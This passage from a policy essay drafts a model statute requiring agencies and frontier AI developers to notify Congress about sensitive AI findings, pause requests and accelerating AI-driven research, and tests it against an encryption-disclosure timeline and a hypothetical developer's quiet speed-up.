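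These bills would also take effect slowly. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that FRONTIER took only seven weeks to go from a discussion draft to a bill. But under the House's July text, developers would have a year after enactment to publish safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. Most of SAFE would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. At METR's estimated doubling time, the best models' time horizon would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

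SAFE's emergency power, which would let the government order a developer to halt a model, would take effect almost immediately, well over a year before most of the bill's other rules. A duty to tell Congress about these orders should take effect on the same day as the power.

SAFE and MONITOR would each change what a notification law has to cover. An evaluator who works inside a company learns things continuously, so no single meeting marks when the government found out. The deadline for notifying Congress should therefore run from the evaluator's first written report or warning. MONITOR would make some notices easier to define, because every refusal to approve a model would be a dated decision. A committee could then check VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected several models.

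### A model statute

The ten clauses below condense the wording proposed in earlier sections. "Congress" means the recipients in clause 4.

> 1. An agency head shall notify Congress in writing within 48 hours after a senior official learns of significant non-public information about a frontier developer's models or research, and no later than 7 days after any of the agency's personnel receive it. The agency shall send an assessment with supporting evidence 30 days after the notice, and an update within 7 days of any significant change.
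> 2. The President shall notify Congress before any official asks or directs a frontier developer to pause research, withhold or alter a model, or keep information secret. In an emergency, notice may follow within 48 hours.
> 3. A frontier developer shall notify Congress within 7 days when a model passes a test established under this Act, or when the developer observes, expects or considers it plausible that AI is causing its models' general capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.
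> 4. Notices go to the full intelligence committees and to the leaders of other committees that oversee the agency. Once for each discovery, the President may limit a notice to the Gang of Eight for 30 days, giving written reasons.
> 5. Each committee may designate two specialists to read its notices and question the people who did the work. The intelligence committees' specialists may also read restricted notices.
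> 6. Within 7 days of a significant briefing or a request, the developer shall send the same recipients a one-page account. If the agency has missed its deadline, the account goes to the full committees.
> 7. Agencies and developers shall log their contacts and send the logs to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community within 15 days of the end of each quarter. The Director of National Intelligence shall send Congress a list of contacts by the same date. The inspector general shall compare the logs and report to the committees within 45 days of the quarter's end.
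> 8. No agreement or official instruction prevents anyone from giving a committee information covered by this Act through its secure procedures. Giving a committee this information does not waive any privilege or trade-secret protection.
> 9. While a notice is more than 15 days late, the agency may not pay for its head's travel, except in an emergency. No agency may use a capability against a foreign target before giving notice of that capability.
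> 10. The Director shall publish rounded figures within 6 months of each half-year and exact figures within 12 months. The Director shall also publish a summary of each request within 30 days of the model's release, an official public statement or the end of repairs, and in any case within 18 months. The Director may extend the 18-month limit once, by up to 12 months, if repairs are unfinished. The powers to restrict or delay notice expire on 30 June 2029 unless Congress renews them, but the duties do not expire.

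The annual intelligence bill is probably the best place for most of the draft, because the committees that write it would receive the notices. Clauses 3 and 6 regulate companies, so they might fit better in SAFE or another Commerce Department bill.

### First run: the encryption disclosures

Suppose the draft had been law since 1 January 2026, and the President had restricted every notice for as long as the draft allowed. The public record gives few exact dates for the encryption talks, so the table marks each date as public, assumed or calculated from the draft. The assumed dates test the deadlines and are not a reconstruction of what happened.

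| Date | Basis | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Assumed ("summer" is public) | Anthropic tells senior officials at the NSA and CAISI that its codebreaking research is moving faster than expected |
| 3 July | Calculated | Both agencies notify the Gang of Eight, and four specialists can read the notices |
| 8 July | Calculated | Anthropic's own account is due |
| 2 August | Calculated | The restriction ends and the agencies' assessments are due |
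| 3 August | Assumed | OpenAI gives a similar briefing about a different method |
| 5 August | Calculated | The agencies notify the Gang of Eight, with a restriction until 4 September |
| 8 September | Assumed | Google gives a briefing about its own progress |
| 10 September | Calculated | The agencies notify the Gang of Eight, with a restriction until 10 October |
| 1 October | Assumed (October is public) | The administration asks Anthropic to pause, after notifying Congress |
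| 15 October | Calculated | Logs and the quarterly list are due |
| 20 October | Assumed | The NSA confirms a weakness and has until 27 October to send an update |
| 2 November | Assumed (November is public) | The administration asks OpenAI and Google to pause, after notifying Congress |
| 14 November | Calculated | The inspector general reports on July to September |
| 25 November | Assumed | The NSA briefs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and has until 2 December to send an update |
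| 2 December | Public | The NSA warns the owners of classified networks |
| 5 December | Public | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement |
| 1 January 2027 | Calculated | Summaries of the requests to pause are due |
| 30 June 2027 | Calculated | Rounded figures for July to December 2026 are due |
| 31 December 2027 | Calculated | Exact figures are due |

For the first month, 12 people connected with Congress could have read the notices about Anthropic. On 2 August the number would have risen to about 64: roughly 40 members of the intelligence committees, four party leaders, eight leaders of other committees, and 12 specialists. They would have had two months to examine the evidence before the request to pause. Members could also have asked in August why the NSA was not yet telling network owners to speed up their move to newer encryption, which it did four months later. The NSA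 could have kept waiting, but it would have had to explain why.

The committees would receive separate notices of a request and an order, so they could also tell whether officials first requested a pause and later ordered one. The public accounts leave this unclear.

In the November audit, the inspector general would compare the NSA's and CAISI's logs with those of the three developers. The auditors would also check that each significant contact had led to a notice and that the specialists had been able to read it.

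By 1 January, the public would learn the dates of the requests and, in general terms, what officials had asked for. The rounded figures six months later would add little in this case, because the companies have already acknowledged their involvement.

On these dates the draft works reasonably well, but the run reveals five faults.

The most serious problem is the word "significant" in clause 1. In July the companies had not broken any encryption and were reporting only unexpectedly fast progress. If the NSA had not yet changed its plans or told anyone outside the agency, its lawyers could say there was nothing significant to report. The committees might then hear nothing until the request to pause, almost three months later.

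Clause 4 allows one restriction "for each discovery". Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, so the President could restrict the notices about each company in turn. Most members would know about Anthropic's work from 2 August but not learn until 10 October that three companies were making similar progress. That is perhaps the most important fact, because if three American companies can do it, a Chinese one may be close to doing it too.

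The seven days allowed for updates create a different problem. On the assumed dates, the committees would not learn that a British agency had been told of the findings until a week later. The public warning could also come out before Congress received an update about it. An agency should tell the committees no later than it tells outsiders, by telephone if necessary.

The audit cannot fully check CAISI's log. Clause 7 makes CAISI send the log to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, but that official has no general right to inspect the records of the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. If a developer listed a meeting that CAISI did not, the inspector general could ask about it but could not demand the records.

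The last fault is duplication. Two agencies would each send a first notice and an assessment for each of the three briefings, or twelve documents. The companies would send three accounts of briefings and three of requests. Three notices of requests and three updates from the NSA would bring the total to 24 documents in about five months, all on one subject. Six of them would be unnecessary if agencies that heard the same briefing could report together.

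These amendments deal with all five:

Under clause 1, a report of faster-than-expected progress on a subject listed in the Act is always significant, and agencies that receive the same briefing may file jointly. An agency must also notify Congress of any plan to tell a foreign government, another company or the public about the matter, and must do so no later than it tells them. Clause 4 limits restrictions on notices about one subject to a total of 30 days in any 12 months, regardless of how many developers or discoveries are involved. Clause 7 lets the inspector general inspect the relevant records of every agency that must keep a log.

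The amendment to clause 4 would remove only the agency's power to hide a second discovery from members who already knew about the first. The executive will object that the second discovery may be far more dangerous. It may be, but the agency could still withhold the details that would let someone reproduce an attack.

### Second run: research that has doubled in speed

The encryption case had meetings, requests and a public warning. The next case has almost nothing to attach a deadline to.

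A hypothetical developer called Elm sells models to the NSA. In 2026 it notifies Congress that its models are improving twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On 1 January 2028 the pace doubles again, though nobody notices at the time. Nothing breaks, and nobody asks Elm to stop.

On 12 January an Elm engineer mentions on a support call that AI agents now run most of the company's experiments overnight. On 9 March Elm moves the expected date for its next model from 30 September to 30 June and tells an NSA purchasing official the same day. On 4 May Elm's head of research remarks to the NSA's deputy director that research is going about twice as fast as last year.

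Even with the amendments from the first run, Congress might hear nothing useful. The support call sounds like small talk, the purchasing official is interested in delivery dates, and the deputy director has heard many executives boast. The earlier proposal would treat related communications as one if they occur within 90 days, but the January call and the May conversation are 113 days apart. The amendment on faster-than-expected progress may not help either if Elm has been predicting a speed-up since 2027.

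Clause 3 does not clearly help, because Elm has already reported doubling its pace and the clause requires no further notice if the pace doubles again. Clause 7 fails in a way that is harder to detect. Everyone would have complied with the law, and the inspector general would find no omissions because the NSA's log and Elm's log would match. But the entries would be vague, such as "product support", "delivery schedule" and "general discussion".

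A more sensitive measurement would not solve the problem. Suppose Elm calculates its pace by dividing a year's total progress by twelve months. It was improving at twice the 2024–25 pace before January and at four times that pace afterwards:

- by the end of March 2028, the yearly average is 2.5 times the 2024–25 pace (nine months at 2 and three at 4);
- by the end of June, it is 3 times;
- by the end of December, it finally reaches 4 times.

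A clause based on observed progress would therefore produce a notice about a year late. Elm could use only the latest three months, but a trend line drawn through a quarter as many results, over a quarter as much time, is about eight times as uncertain if the results are equally scattered. Even with a year of data, the range for Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, and a range eight times as wide would be almost useless to Congress.

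The statute needs evidence that changes sooner than test results do. A developer's own plans are the obvious place to look, because it has to book computing power and assign staff before it trains a model. Clause 3 could therefore read:

> 3. (a) Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, each frontier developer shall send Congress a pace statement containing:
>
> - its estimate of how fast its models' general capabilities improved over the past year, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, using a method filed in advance;
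> - the range of plausible values;
> - the date on which it expects to finish its next frontier model;
> - the share of its research that AI carries out;
> - any different estimate it has given to an agency, investor or evaluator.
>
> (b) The developer shall notify Congress within 7 days when it:
>
> - observes, expects or considers plausible each further doubling of its pace; or
> - cuts by a third or more the remaining time to its next frontier model or to a capability level set under this Act.
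>
> (c) The developer shall state how much of the change it attributes to AI. The duty to notify does not depend on the answer.
>
> (d) The developer shall also notify Congress within 7 days when a model passes a test set under this Act.

On 9 March Elm had 205 days left under its old plan and 113 under the new one, a cut of 45 percent. It would have to notify Congress by 16 March.

| Date in 2028 | What Congress receives |
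|---|---|
| 16 March | Notice that Elm has brought its next model forward by three months |
| 15 April | A pace statement with a measured speed-up of 2.5 times, the new date and the share of research that AI does |
| 11 May | Notice of a possible further doubling, based on the head of research's remark |
| 15 July | A pace statement with a measured speed-up of 3 times, and the head of research's higher estimate beside it |

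The July statement may be the most useful. Elm measured a speed-up of 3 times, while its head of research has in effect claimed 4. The committees' specialists can ask whether the executive was exaggerating, measuring something different, or describing a change that the yearly average does not yet show.

Part (c) avoids an argument that could delay the notice for months. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to tell routine AI development from AI that improves itself, and when the second calls for stronger safeguards. A regulator that wants to stop a dangerous kind of research needs an answer, but a committee that only wants to know whether research has sped up can ask for the developer's view and make up its own mind later.

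There would be some false alarms. Elm might bring a model forward because a new data centre opened early or a rival announced a launch. In such cases a one-page explanation would be enough, and a committee could reasonably want to know about the data centre anyway.

Elm could also leave its official plan unchanged while everyone worked to a different date. The statute should therefore treat a date given to a customer, chip supplier or investor as part of the plan. In this case the NSA's purchasing official would have a record of that date. The reference to a capability level covers developers that release small updates every few weeks and have no single "next model" to bring forward.

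The pace statement would contain information that could move share prices. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that insider-trading law applies to members of Congress and their staff, but does not stop them from owning shares in the companies they oversee. Anyone who reads the statements should have to sell any shares in frontier developers and their main chip suppliers or put them in a blind trust, though some members would dislike this rule more than anything else in the draft.

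Other bills could reduce the paperwork. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. SAFE would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, according to Hashim and colleagues. CAISI would need much the same figures for either task, so a developer could file one statement and send it to CAISI and the committees at the same time. The committees should not have to rely on CAISI to forward it, because a late or edited copy would leave them as poorly informed as they are now.
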